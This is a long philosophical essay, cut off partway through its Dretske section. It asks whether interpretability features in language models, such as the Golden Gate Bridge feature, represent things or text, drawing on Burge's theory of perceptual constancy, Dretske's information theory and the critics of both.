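# Invariance across languages, wordings and images as evidence that language-model features represent things

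## What it would be for a feature to represent a thing and not a word

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these models, called features, that respond to recognisable subjects such as a person, a city or a type of mistake in computer code. Some features respond to their subject in English, French and Chinese, in different spellings and wordings, and, in some models, in pictures. It is natural to say that such a feature represents the subject itself, for example the city rather than one of its names. Whether the evidence supports that description is a question for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained models. It is also an old question in the philosophy of perception. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Tyler Burge treats a comparable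 stability as the mark of perceiving an objective world.

The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024) and reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The feature activates on text about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, and the model's output turns towards the bridge when researchers set the feature to a high value. They describe the feature as responding to "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", which leaves open whether it represents the bridge itself or descriptions of it.

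### From the bridge to the feature

A chain of causes links the bridge to the feature. Light from the bridge reaches people who drive across it or look at it from a ferry, and they form beliefs about it, such as that it is orange and that fog often hides it. Some of them write their beliefs down, and others who have never been to California repeat, translate and garble what they wrote. A program then cuts the resulting text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words. The model performs a long series of calculations on these tokens, during which the feature takes a high value.

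A thing can influence a feature through text at two stages. During training, a huge number of passages adjust the model's internal weights until the feature exists. Afterwards, a single passage triggers it. The thing can have much more influence at one stage than at the other. If someone invents a story today about a bridge they have never seen, the bridge itself has little effect on the story, but the feature that the story triggers was formed from text that the bridge helped to shape. In a blog post on their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning about a thing through other people does not break the connection to it, since people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and testimony. They concede that a language model's complete dependence on such intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case.

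A photograph connects the bridge to the model more directly than text does. Light from the bridge strikes a camera sensor, the sensor records pixel values, and the model takes those values as input. This process doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the bridge, except any that led someone to photograph it.

When a feature fires on text about a bridge, that is evidence that the tokens are of a certain sort, that the passage concerns the bridge, that its writer had the bridge in mind, and that the bridge exists. These are all links in one causal chain, and nothing in the chain determines which of them the feature is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a related puzzle for anyone who explains what a thought is about by what causes it. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs when no dog is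 present, and a causal theorist has to avoid counting the question as part of what the thought means. This is a side case for a human perceiver but the only case for a model that reads text, because the bridge itself is never in the model's input.

### Tokens, activations and features

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). By the middle of the stack, the vector for "bridge" in a text about San Francisco is quite different from the vector for "bridge" in a text about dentistry. An activation is the vector at one token position in one layer.

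Most neurons, the individual numbers in these vectors, do not correspond to a single subject. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because a space with very many dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though each feature then interferes a little with others. More exactly, a feature is a direction in this space of activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input and affects the output.

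To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation, a vector of $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of features. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

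Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$. $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is row $i$ of a table of learned weights, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how strongly the activation points in that row's direction. The learned number $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is added to the result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is −3, a dot product of 5 gives the feature a strength of 2, and a dot product of 2 gives it a strength of 0.

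The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned vector that the decoder adds every time, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the learned vector that the decoder keeps for feature $i$. That vector, scaled to length one, is the feature's direction. Training makes $R + \lambda S$, averaged over many activations, as small as it can, where

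$$R = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2, \qquad S = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|$$

and the upright bars stand for the length of a vector. $R$ penalises a bad reconstruction. $S$ penalises active features, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

Templeton and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which is enough to find interesting things but leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained.

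The training objective of a sparse autoencoder rewards a faithful and economical copy of the model's activations, and it contains no reference to bridges. People, or another language model, add the name "Golden Gate Bridge" later, after inspecting the inputs on which the feature fires. Grindrod compares the decomposition to printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, so a stock of shared strips could rebuild a great many words. The strips are real components of the printed words, but they have no meaning. The analogy is a bit unfair to sparse autoencoders, since their features often do match recognisable subjects, as Grindrod grants. It still shows that the decomposition alone does not supply content.

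Labels also don't settle whether a feature represents a thing or talk of that thing. Grindrod's random sample of features from Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, includes ones labelled "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "terms related to bonuses and rewards". Whoever writes such a label has mainly texts to go on, and would probably choose the same words whether the feature stood for roofs or for talk of roofs, even though theAI label, taken literally, describes a kind of text.

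### The distality problem

In machine learning, "representation" usually means any useful internal encoding, but philosophers require more. Millière and Buckner report that theories of content have converged on two conditions: the state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information in its processing. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. The bridge feature largely meets the conditions of information and use, but these don't determine whether it represents the bridge or text about the bridge, because the feature carries information about the bridge by carrying information about text, and the model uses both together.

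The proximal stimulus is what reaches a system's input directly, such as light on the retina for an eye, or tokens or pixels for a model. A state has distal content when it represents something further back in the causal chain, such as a bridge rather than the word for it. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one.

In human vision, it is obvious what is represented, but not why. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not the light it reflects. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, they would not try to walk over and sit on it. A model that only produces text provides no such evidence, because it responds to words with more words. Appealing to function does not straightforwardly help either. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save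 Distal Content?* gives the example of a toad with brain cells that fire when a worm goes by. The toad's visual system has the function of making those cells fire in response to worms, but it also has the function of making them fire in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, because that is how it gets them to fire in response to worms.

Many different strings activate the bridge feature, which suggests that it isn't about any particular one, but it could still represent the inputs rather than the bridge that is their common cause. Its content would then be disjunctive: "Golden Gate Bridge" or "金門大橋" or "Cầu Cổng Vàng" or a certain arrangement of pixels, and so on down a very long list. Philosophers also discuss a different disjunction, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state means fly-or-bee, the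 frog is never mistaken about a bee. Flies and bees are both things in the world, so that puzzle concerns how a representation can be wrong, not whether it represents an input or the input's cause.

The same problem arises when researchers compare whole models. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the finding that different models, even ones that handle different kinds of data, arrange their inputs in more similar ways as they grow. They accept that models may share structure but deny that this shows what the structure represents, since any of many points on the causal path could determine its content.

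Whether a feature represents something in the world is easily confused with the separate question of exactly what it represents. A feature that is about something in the world could stand for the bridge, for the property of being a San Francisco landmark, or for a relation between the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) credits the philosopher David Chalmers with warning that loose talk of "features" hides such differences. Garson calls the choice among properties of one object the "vertical" problem and distinguishes it from the problem of distance.

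### Changing the surface form and keeping the subject

The surface form is the particular spelling, wording, language or image in which the model receives a subject. It can change in four ways, and what stays the same depends on which way it changes.

| Change | Example | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Golden Gate Brigde" | some of the tokens | the word, its language, its meaning, the subject |
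| Paraphrase | "the suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" | the words, and what they literally say about the subject | the language, the subject |
| Language | "мост Золотые Ворота" | vocabulary, grammar, often the script | the subject, and usually the meaning |
| Modality (the kind of input) | a photograph of the bridge | everything verbal | the subject |

If a feature still activates when a name is misspelled, that shows it tolerates typing errors and not much else. Translation is a bigger change, but how big depends on the language. The Russian name translates "Golden Gate", while the Greek one, "γέφυρα Γκόλντεν Γκέιτ", only respells its sound, so a model that knows the Greek alphabet well could recognize the name without translating it. Translation also normally preserves both the meaning and the thing referred to, so it cannot show which of them the feature follows. A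 paraphrase can separate the two, since "the suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" differ in meaning but refer to the same bridge.

To count as representing the Golden Gate Bridge, a feature must be both invariant and selective. It is invariant if it responds the same way when the surface form changes but the subject does not. It is selective if it stops responding when the subject changes, even if the surface form stays similar. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A feature that fired on every input would be perfectly invariant but would represent nothing in particular. A feature that fired only on the exact English string "Golden Gate Bridge" would correctly ignore Golden Gate Park, but it would be a string detector.

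Another feature from Templeton and colleagues shows how to test for both selectivity and invariance. It fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program, and on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It did not fire when the researchers put "rihgt" into ordinary English directions for a walk, so it is selective even when the surface form stays the same. It also fired on correctly spelt code that divides one by zero, so it is invariant across a large change of form. The feature evidently tracks errors in code rather than odd spellings. The distality problem hardly arises for it, though, because a bug is a fact about the text in front of the model, whereas the bridge is outside that text.

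Of the two halves, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity and sensitivity, specificity is easier to measure. They took roughly a thousand activations of each of several features and had another model grade how well the text fitted the proposed label. They had no comparable method for sensitivity, because measuring it requires an unbiased supply of texts about a subject, including ones nobody would think to try. Claims of invariance therefore tend to rest on hand-picked examples.

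### Models that read and models that also take images

If a model takes in only text, we can test its features only on words. Even if a feature responds in the same way across a hundred languages, a sceptic can explain each new success by saying that the feature represents a broader category of text. A feature in a model that also takes in images can respond to something that isn't a word, which looks like better evidence that it represents the thing.

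A feature's shared response to images and words is different evidence from its invariance across wordings or languages. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in the preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how vision-language models can learn from pairs of images and captions by predicting whether a given image and text belong together. Images and words with related content end up close together in the model's space because they occur together in the data. A shared response to a photograph and a name could therefore reflect how people write captions. Pixels, like tokens, are also inputs to the model rather than the things those inputs are about, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that without the right learning history, a model that receives pixels represents only patterns among them.

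Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in which Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature, takes images as well as text. They trained their autoencoder on text alone and were struck that its features fired on images anyway. But they were using text to find directions in a model that had access to both, so the result gives no reason to expect that a model without images would connect the bridge's name with its appearance.

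### Three answers

One answer is that the bridge feature is about the bridge, because the bridge is what the names, descriptions and photographs have in common, and a response that stays constant across all of them is tracking it. A rival answer is that the feature stands for a textual category, a class of texts or expressions grouped by meaning, topic or use, such as "passages about the bridge", and that invariance shows only how abstract the category is. The third answer is that content depends on selection history, the past process of evolution or training that kept a state because of what it did. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, published version) defends this view in general form. On this view, the feature is about the bridge only if it carries information about the bridge and training kept it for doing so.

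## Perceptual constancy in Burge's theory of objective representation

The first of these answers resembles an argument by Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that perceptual constancy separates animals that perceive their surroundings from those that merely react to them. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent an attribute or object as the same despite large changes in proximal stimulation. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many names seems to do something similar, but whether Burge's reasoning applies to it depends on details that are easy to leave out. Burge gave a much shorter version of the argument in a lecture, *Origins of Perception* (2010), which is also available in Portuguese as Barcellos's *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"* (2026).

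### From ambiguous stimulation to a definite perception

Burge's argument starts from a problem in the science of vision, which he calls the underdetermination problem. Light from a scene falls on the retina, and receptors record its intensity at each point. Optics determines which flat pattern a given scene will produce, but infinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced the same pattern. People and many other animals still see one definite scene, and usually the right one.

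Seeing shades of grey is a simple case of perceptual constancy. The light that reaches the eye from a sheet of paper depends on how much light falls on the sheet and what fraction it reflects. A white sheet that reflects 90 per cent of 100 units of light and a dark grey sheet that reflects 9 per cent of 1,000 units both send back 90 units, so that amount alone doesn't determine the shade. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe one proposed solution, the anchoring theory of Gilchrist and colleagues (1999). On this theory, the visual system compares the surfaces in view and treats the brightest as white, which lets it assign definite shades to the rest. The rule usually works, but it makes a grey surface look white when that surface is the brightest in view.

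Burge calls rules like this formation principles. They are law-like regularities in how a visual system turns stimulation into perceptions, and they favour some possible causes over others, mainly those common in the animal's normal surroundings. The animal doesn't know these principles or reason with them. Burge thinks its visual system obeys them without representing them, just as the solar system obeys Kepler's laws.

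The resulting state can be accurate or inaccurate. The stimulation triggers a perception of just one of the causes that could have produced it, so if an unusual cause produces the same stimulation, the animal sees something that isn't there, even though its eyes and brain are working normally. Burge argues that vision scientists need the notion of accuracy because their theories explain how accurate perceptions form and when illusions occur. Since those theories succeed, he takes representation to be a real psychological kind.

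In what Burge calls objectification, a perceptual system uses constancies to separate what is due to the animal's own receptors and viewpoint from what is due to the environment.

### Size constancy worked through

If an object of height $h$ faces the eye at a distance $d$, the angle it takes up in the field of view is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{h}{2d}\right)$$

An insect 1 cm tall takes up about 2 degrees of the visual field from 28.6 cm away and about 33 degrees from 1.7 cm away, though its size hasn't changed. Much larger objects can produce either angle, so the angle alone isn't enough to tell a small, nearby object from a large, distant one.

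| Object | Distance | Visual angle | Would a detector of 2-degree images respond? | Would a detector of 1 cm objects respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm insect | 28.6 cm | 2° | yes | yes |
| 1 cm insect | 1.7 cm | 33° | no | yes |
| 10 cm object | 286 cm | 2° | yes | no |
| 17 cm object | 28.6 cm | 33° | no | no |

A visual system can behave like the detector in the last column only if it has some clue to distance. Rearranging the formula gives $h = 2d\tan(\theta/2)$, so an angle of 2 degrees corresponds to a height of 1 cm at a distance of 28.6 cm and 10 cm at 286 cm.

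Frogs seem to manage this. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote the philosopher Peter Schulte's summary of the research. Scientists at first thought that certain cells in the frog's retina, which respond to small dark moving spots and were nicknamed "bug detectors", were almost solely responsible for triggering its feeding response. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object causes it, but do respond to a large spot if a small, very close object causes it. In the terms used for features, the frog's response is invariant across the first two rows of the table and selective between the first row and the third.

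### Registering information without perceiving

Plants are sensitive to light, and a water pump can be sensitive to the water level. Burge says that such things register information. A state registers information when it correlates with something. In most cases, it also depends causally on that thing and has the function of correlating with it. Burge doesn't object to calling this representation, but he thinks the word then adds nothing to the explanation already given by statistics, causes and functions.

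Burge thinks that having a function isn't enough for accuracy, because functions are practical. An animal that constantly detects predators that aren't there may survive very well. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), Burge says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

Some of Burge's examples of mere registration involve impressive navigation. Salmon return across thousands of miles of ocean to the place where they spawn, often by following a series of chemical cues. Ants can wander away from the nest by a winding route and return in nearly a straight line by keeping a running total of their movements. An ant that has gone 3 metres east and 4 metres north, for example, is 5 metres from home, and the total also gives the direction. In many animals, the only inputs to this total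 are the effort of each step and the strain on the joints at each turn. According to the lecture, scientists can fully explain this navigation without supposing that any of the animal's states is accurate or inaccurate. The running total corresponds to the layout of the space around the ant, but Burge denies that this makes it a representation of space.

By this standard, a language model could perform very complicated calculations and have activations that closely match the layout of the world without representing anything. Tolerance of small variations, such as misspellings, wouldn't be enough to show representation either, since Burge points out that all sensory systems filter out noise.

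### How much Burge claims for constancy

Burge describes the role of constancies more firmly in some parts of *Origins of Objectivity* than in others. Adams and Maher quote him as writing that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient for perceptual objectification and perceptual representation". Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, quotes a more hesitant sentence, in which Burge says that perceptual systems objectify by using constancies, but that he is only "inclined to believe" there is no other way.

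The lecture, in Barcellos's translation, is more explicit about the status of each half. Burge calls the sufficiency claim trivial, because a perceptual constancy is by definition a capacity to perceive, so any system that has one is a perceptual system. He presents the necessity claim mainly as an empirical conjecture about the sensory systems that exist today, that where scientists find no constancy, they turn out not to need the notion of accuracy. He is also inclined to believe the stronger claim that a capacity couldn't count as perceptual if it lacked any constancy and couldn't represent anything in the environment under varying stimulation. He bases this on a judgement about what leads scientists to talk of accuracy, and says it doesn't come from analysing the concept of perception.

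Burge kept constancies central to his writing over the next few years. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he describes perceptual states as "embedded in perceptual constancies", and in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez he says the same of the discriminations on which perceptual content depends. *Perception* (2022) develops a formal semantics for perceptual states, which Burge treats as the most primitive type of representational mind.

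Because the sufficiency claim is trivial, it gives us no independent test of whether a language-model feature represents something. To apply it, we would first have to establish that the feature's invariance is a *perceptual* constancy, and by Burge's definition that already means that the feature represents something. He says that some stable responses to varying stimulation are not perceptual constancies, and he doesn't try to define the difference in other terms. He does give some signs of it, chiefly that the processing is organised around specific attributes of the environment, but invariance on its own is not one of them.

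### What is lost when the inputs are text

Burge's theory is about perception, which he separates from thought. In *Reply to Block*, he calls the part of a mental state that attributes a property or a kind to something an "attributive". The visual system produces attributives for shapes, but only conceptual thought supplies one for economic recessions. People can see something as a pine tree or a piano, but only by seeing properties such as its shape and colour. A text feature for the bridge doesn't depend on perceiving such properties. It responds to words, which already have meanings because people use them to talk about things. In Burge's theory, constancy explains how representation begins, in creatures as simple as bees and spiders, from inputs that represent nothing, so it can't have that role when the inputs are sentences.

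Burge could still accept that the feature is about the bridge. In the interview, he says that some concepts, especially those we express in language, depend on our relations to other people, on whom we rely for our connection to the environment. A feature might get its content in a similar way, through the people who wrote the training text. But that argument would depend on the model's relation to those writers, and the feature's response to many different names would be irrelevant to it.

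Each constancy also concerns a specific attribute, such as size, shape or lightness, and each involves different variations. Size constancy has to allow for distance, and geometry determines how an object's image shrinks as the object moves away. No such law connects "Golden Gate Bridge" with "金門大橋". People could have given the bridge a different name in either language, and a model has to learn the pairing from how people use the words. We explain the frog's constancy by the insect's size and its distance from the eye, but we might be able to explain why the feature responds to both names without mentioning any of the bridge's own properties. Photographs are more like the perceptual case, because the image of a bridge changes lawfully with the camera's position.

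Burge holds that perception belongs to the whole animal. Henry Taylor quotes his definition of it as "objective sensory representation by the individual". The frog itself sees the insect and acts on what it sees. A feature's effect on a model's output doesn't establish that the model is the kind of individual that perceives anything. With a model, we also lack the evidence that an animal's bodily actions provide, such as a frog aiming its tongue at a place in front of it.

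The most serious loss is biology, which Burge relies on, rather than constancy, for much of his explanation of why perception is about distant things. Animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them represented anything. He holds that the things they dealt with in those activities are, at first sight, the sorts of things that perception can be about. Frogs, for example, eat insects, not retinal images. According to the interview, this constraint "tends to rule out" whole categories of candidates, including proximal stimulations. Constancies and the animal's powers of discrimination then help to settle which particular things it represents. Burge likewise says in *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014) that the causal relations involved in activities such as eating help to set the framework within which perceptual states have their natures.

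A language model has no biological activities such as eating. The activity that has shaped it most is predicting tokens, which are proximal stimuli. Applied to models by analogy, Burge's biological constraint would therefore seem to favour the view that features represent text. Predicting text about bridges may well be easier for a system that keeps track of bridges, and one could take this as a reason to think its features represent bridges. But that argument is about what training rewards, and Burge's account of constancy doesn't support it.

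### A grouping that faces explain

Burge does offer some support to those who deny that the bridge feature is about a long list of strings. People recognise faces that are partly hidden or disfigured, and sketches with half the lines missing. The shapes that lead someone to see a face are therefore so varied that no geometrical term covers them all. In a footnote to *Reply to Block*, Burge says it would be a mistake to call the collection "disjunctive" for that reason. Faces explain why the visual system groups these shapes together, which is enough to make the grouping a real kind. By the same reasoning, if the bridge explains why a model groups certain strings and images together, the grouping isn't an arbitrary list.

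Burge's next point, a distinction between two states, is less helpful to the view that the feature represents the bridge. One state applies to all the shapes that signal a face to a given person, and the other attributes a face. The first is still about shapes, even though it exists because of faces. If we convinced someone that a certain pattern wasn't a face, they would stop applying the face attributive but continue to apply the shape attributive. A bridge feature could in principle be like either state. If it is like the first, it stands for the kind of passage that signals the bridge, even though it exists because of the bridge. Burge's example also suggests a way to tell which state the feature resembles, by checking whether it stops firing once the text makes clear that an apparent reference to the bridge isn't one.

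### Does a state need constancy to be accurate?

Burge's critics doubt the theory even for animals. Schwarz objects that Burge merely stipulates that constancy is required. Smell and the sense of temperature involve few constancies, so Burge classes them as largely non-perceptual and denies that they have content. Schwarz asks how they could then influence our beliefs, and whether our sense of temperature sometimes misrepresents how hot a thing is. Burge even denies that the visual states guiding a honeybee as it flies fast along its route have content, although he knows biologists attribute content to them.

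The best reply is that the conjecture is open to correction. Burge says in the lecture that if researchers find constancies in smell, then smell is perceptual in those respects. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about temperature, that a state could be wrong without any constancy at all. If Schwarz is right, a feature that responded to only one spelling of one name could still represent the bridge.

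Ganson and colleagues argue against the connection between constancy and the underdetermination problem. When a fruit fly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes just as it would if the world had moved. Flies turn to follow movements in the world, so a fly that couldn't tell the two apart would keep reacting to its own turns. It can plausibly tell them apart by using the signals that its nervous system sends to its muscles. If the scene has shifted by 10 degrees and the fly's own turn accounts for all 10, nothing outside has moved. This subtraction produces constancy without any assumptions about which causes are likely. Burge denies that some such cases are genuine constancies, and Ganson and colleagues regard this as an ad hoc way to save his theory.

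Ganson and colleagues also argue that perception can occur without constancy. When we look at something nearby, our eyes turn inwards. If a person's eyes are 6 cm apart and they look at a point one metre straight ahead, their two lines of sight meet at an angle of about 3.4 degrees, and the visual system can work out the distance from that angle. Burge regards this as a clear example of perception and attributes it to a constancy of distance. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't recognise any such constancy, and that the distance follows from the angles by geometry, so formation principles aren't needed to determine it. Burge answers that the angles don't guarantee that there is an object where the lines of sight meet. This is true, but the visual system was calculating only the distance to that point.

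If Burge instead counts every stable response as a constancy, the notion becomes too broad to be useful. Ganson and colleagues give the example of a drinker who can still taste the juniper in a gin after someone has diluted it very slightly. The same worry applies to language-model features, because a feature unaffected by capitalization would then have a constancy.

The last argument from Ganson and colleagues concerns what content explains. Suppose a frog snaps at small moving things by a fixed reflex, and one day all the small moving things in its pond are plastic pellets. The frog will keep snapping. Its behaviour depends on the state that triggers it, not on what the state indicates, so they conclude that the content explains nothing, however good the frog's size constancy may be. Burge could answer that content explains why the frog responds alike to images of such different sizes.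 The two sides disagree about whether that explanation needs the notion of accuracy or only a correlation with real size.

### Distance, spheres and borrowed content

Adams and Maher draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy isn't sufficient for representation. Mammals shiver when their core temperature drops. Shivering has the function of indicating the drop, and it can go wrong, as when an animal shivers at a normal temperature. Burge would still call it a mere sensory response. A constancy mechanism also has the function of indicating something and can also go wrong, but it indicates something further away. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should give an indicator conditions of accuracy. They also don't accept that the mechanism separates appearance from reality, since it separates the image on the retina from the table that causes it, and both are real.

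Burge's best reply is that an illusion isn't a malfunction. When the brightest grey surface in a scene looks white, the visual system is working normally, so the error must differ in kind from a biological failure. But I don't think this can be the whole answer, because simple devices can also make errors while working normally.

A working thermostat will switch off the heating in a cold room if there is a candle beneath it. Burge therefore needs the further claim that scientists have to mention accuracy to explain vision but not to explain thermostats.

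Adams and Maher also consider the suggestion that variation in the proximal stimulus is what matters. A cube casts a different outline on the retina from each direction, but a sphere always casts the same one, so the suggestion oddly implies that we represent cubes and not spheres. Burge has a good answer, that constancy is a property of a capacity and not of each occasion on which an animal uses it. The capacity that lets us see a sphere's shape also copes with cubes. Adams and Maher say that the example isn't decisive. Similarly, a model's features may still be able to represent a subject with only one name, provided that the model copes with variation elsewhere.

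Their other main argument uses Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is derivative when a thing inherits it from something else that already has the same content, as a secret signal gets its meaning from an agreement between two people. Otherwise it is original. Some intentionality must be original, or there would be nothing to inherit.

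Adams and Maher hold that a system has original intentionality only if it can change its own behaviour when it fails to meet a standard of accuracy. A man who tells himself to shut his mouth can do so, but a window can't respond when someone says it should be shut. Constancy mechanisms are like the window because they can't detect their own errors. They regularly get sizes somewhat wrong because the size of the retinal image influences the result. For example, to an approaching driver, a dash in the line between two lanes seems to grow from about one metre long to about three (Olin 2016, *Burge on Perception and Sensation*).

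The argument seems to confuse a mechanism's inability to correct itself with its having inherited its content from something else, as a secret signal does. A frog's constancy mechanism may be unable to correct itself, but nobody agreed on what its states would mean. Adams and Maher also allow that constancy mechanisms can contribute to genuine representation as parts of a larger system. They suggest vervet monkeys as a possible example, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. So their argument counts more against representation by the mechanism alone than against representation by the whole animal.

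Both ideas apply more strongly to a language model's feature than to a frog. The words that trigger the feature are a standard case of derivative intentionality, because their meaning comes from the people who use them. During training, an outside procedure compares the model's predictions with the text and adjusts the weights, so the feature, like the window, doesn't correct itself.

### Constancy without going beyond the stimulus

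Olin argues that Burge hasn't managed to separate perception from mere sensation. One difficulty is that some constancies may depend on something that stays the same in the stimulation itself. For example, two patches of a wall might produce signals of 40 and 10 in one type of colour receptor. If the light doubles, the signals become 80 and 20, but the ratio is still 4 to 1. Olin cites Foster and Nascimento (1994), who showed that such ratios could in principle support colour constancy, at least for the relations between colours. A visual system that used them would respond the same way under different lights by responding to a more abstract property of the light reaching the eye.

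This is very close to the suspicion that a feature that responds to many names for the bridge is responding to an abstract property of text. In the animal's case, Burge can reply that the ratio is only the means by which the animal sees surface colours, and that the animal deals with surfaces when it looks for food. That reply relies on his biological constraint. A defender of the bridge feature would have to find something in the model's training or use that supports a similar reply.

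## The case that invariance shows content about things

Burge's theory is about perception, and linking "Golden Gate Bridge" with "金門大橋" isn't perception. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave two versions of an older argument that isn't limited to perception, one in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and the other in his paper "Misrepresentation" (1986). In both versions, a state that many different stimuli can produce is about their common source. Dretske was thinking of animals and people, but the argument seems to fit the bridge feature too, since names, descriptions and photographs can all trigger it.

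### One experience, many stimuli

Dretske starts from a strict definition of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s\text{ is }F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. Given $k$, the signal must make it certain that $s$ is $F$, and $k$ alone must not. For example, a fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the tank is never empty when the gauge gives that reading.

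One of Dretske's reasons for demanding certainty is that information has to survive being passed along a chain. If a probability of 90 per cent were enough, a copy could carry information about an original, and the original about its source, while the copy carried none about the source. Two links of 91 per cent each can leave only about 83 per cent from end to end, and the chain from a bridge through writers, copyists and tokens to a feature has many more links. Dretske still thinks signals can meet this standard, because he takes normal background conditions for granted. For example, he ignores the possibility that the spring in a voltmeter might turn to putty.

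This definition doesn't solve the distality problem, because a signal usually carries information about every stage of the chain that produced it. When someone hears a doorbell, their experience carries information about the bell, but it seems to carry information about the vibration of their eardrums as well. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on the Brains blog, quotes Dretske's reply from the 1981 book. Our experience of an object stays much the same while the activity of our receptors varies a great deal, so it carries information about the object and not about the receptors. (He has a separate test for causes further away than the bell, such as someone pressing the button.)

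A made-up example shows how this follows from the definition. Suppose that 50 equally common patterns of light on the retina can each give someone the experience of a white cup. Given the experience, the probability of each pattern is 0.02, while the probability that a white cup is present is 1 in normal conditions. The experience therefore carries the information that there is a white cup, but not that any particular pattern is on the retina.

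Dretske extends the idea from experience to recognition. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard information about the size, orientation and colour of each example. If it passed on everything it received, it wouldn't be recognising anything. The inputs that lead to a single belief may have no physical property in common. In that case, Dretske writes, "the only thing they have in common is the information they bear", and he thinks we can explain their shared effect only by mentioning that information.

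### Beliefs that don't reveal their source

Dretske's other argument in the 1981 book is about beliefs. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* reports his example, the belief that Elmer died. People might believe this because they saw it happen, heard it from a friend, or read it in the newspaper. The belief is the same in each case, and it carries no information about how they came to hold it. According to Dretske, voltmeters don't have beliefs because a voltmeter's pointer does carry information about what moved it. A voltage can move the pointer only by driving a current, which produces a magnetic field, which turns the part that holds the pointer, so the pointer's position carries information about the current and the field as well as the voltage.

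In some ways, the bridge feature is more like the belief. You can't tell from a high value whether the model read an English name, read a Vietnamese one or received a photograph. Other parts of the model's activations may well record the language, but that is consistent with the comparison, since someone who believes that Elmer died may also remember the newspaper.

The comparison is weaker, though, for a model that takes only text. A person can learn of Elmer's death by seeing it, without relying on anyone's report. The bridge can affect a text-only model only through text about it. Like the current in the voltmeter, that text is a stage every route passes through, so by Dretske's standard the feature would carry information about the text too. A model that also takes photographs is closer to the believer, because it has a route that doesn't involve text.

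### Two signs of the same thing

By 1986, Dretske had changed his theory to explain how a representation can be wrong. A state can't carry the information that there is a snake unless there is one. He therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, where indicating is much the same as carrying information. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can represent something that isn't so.

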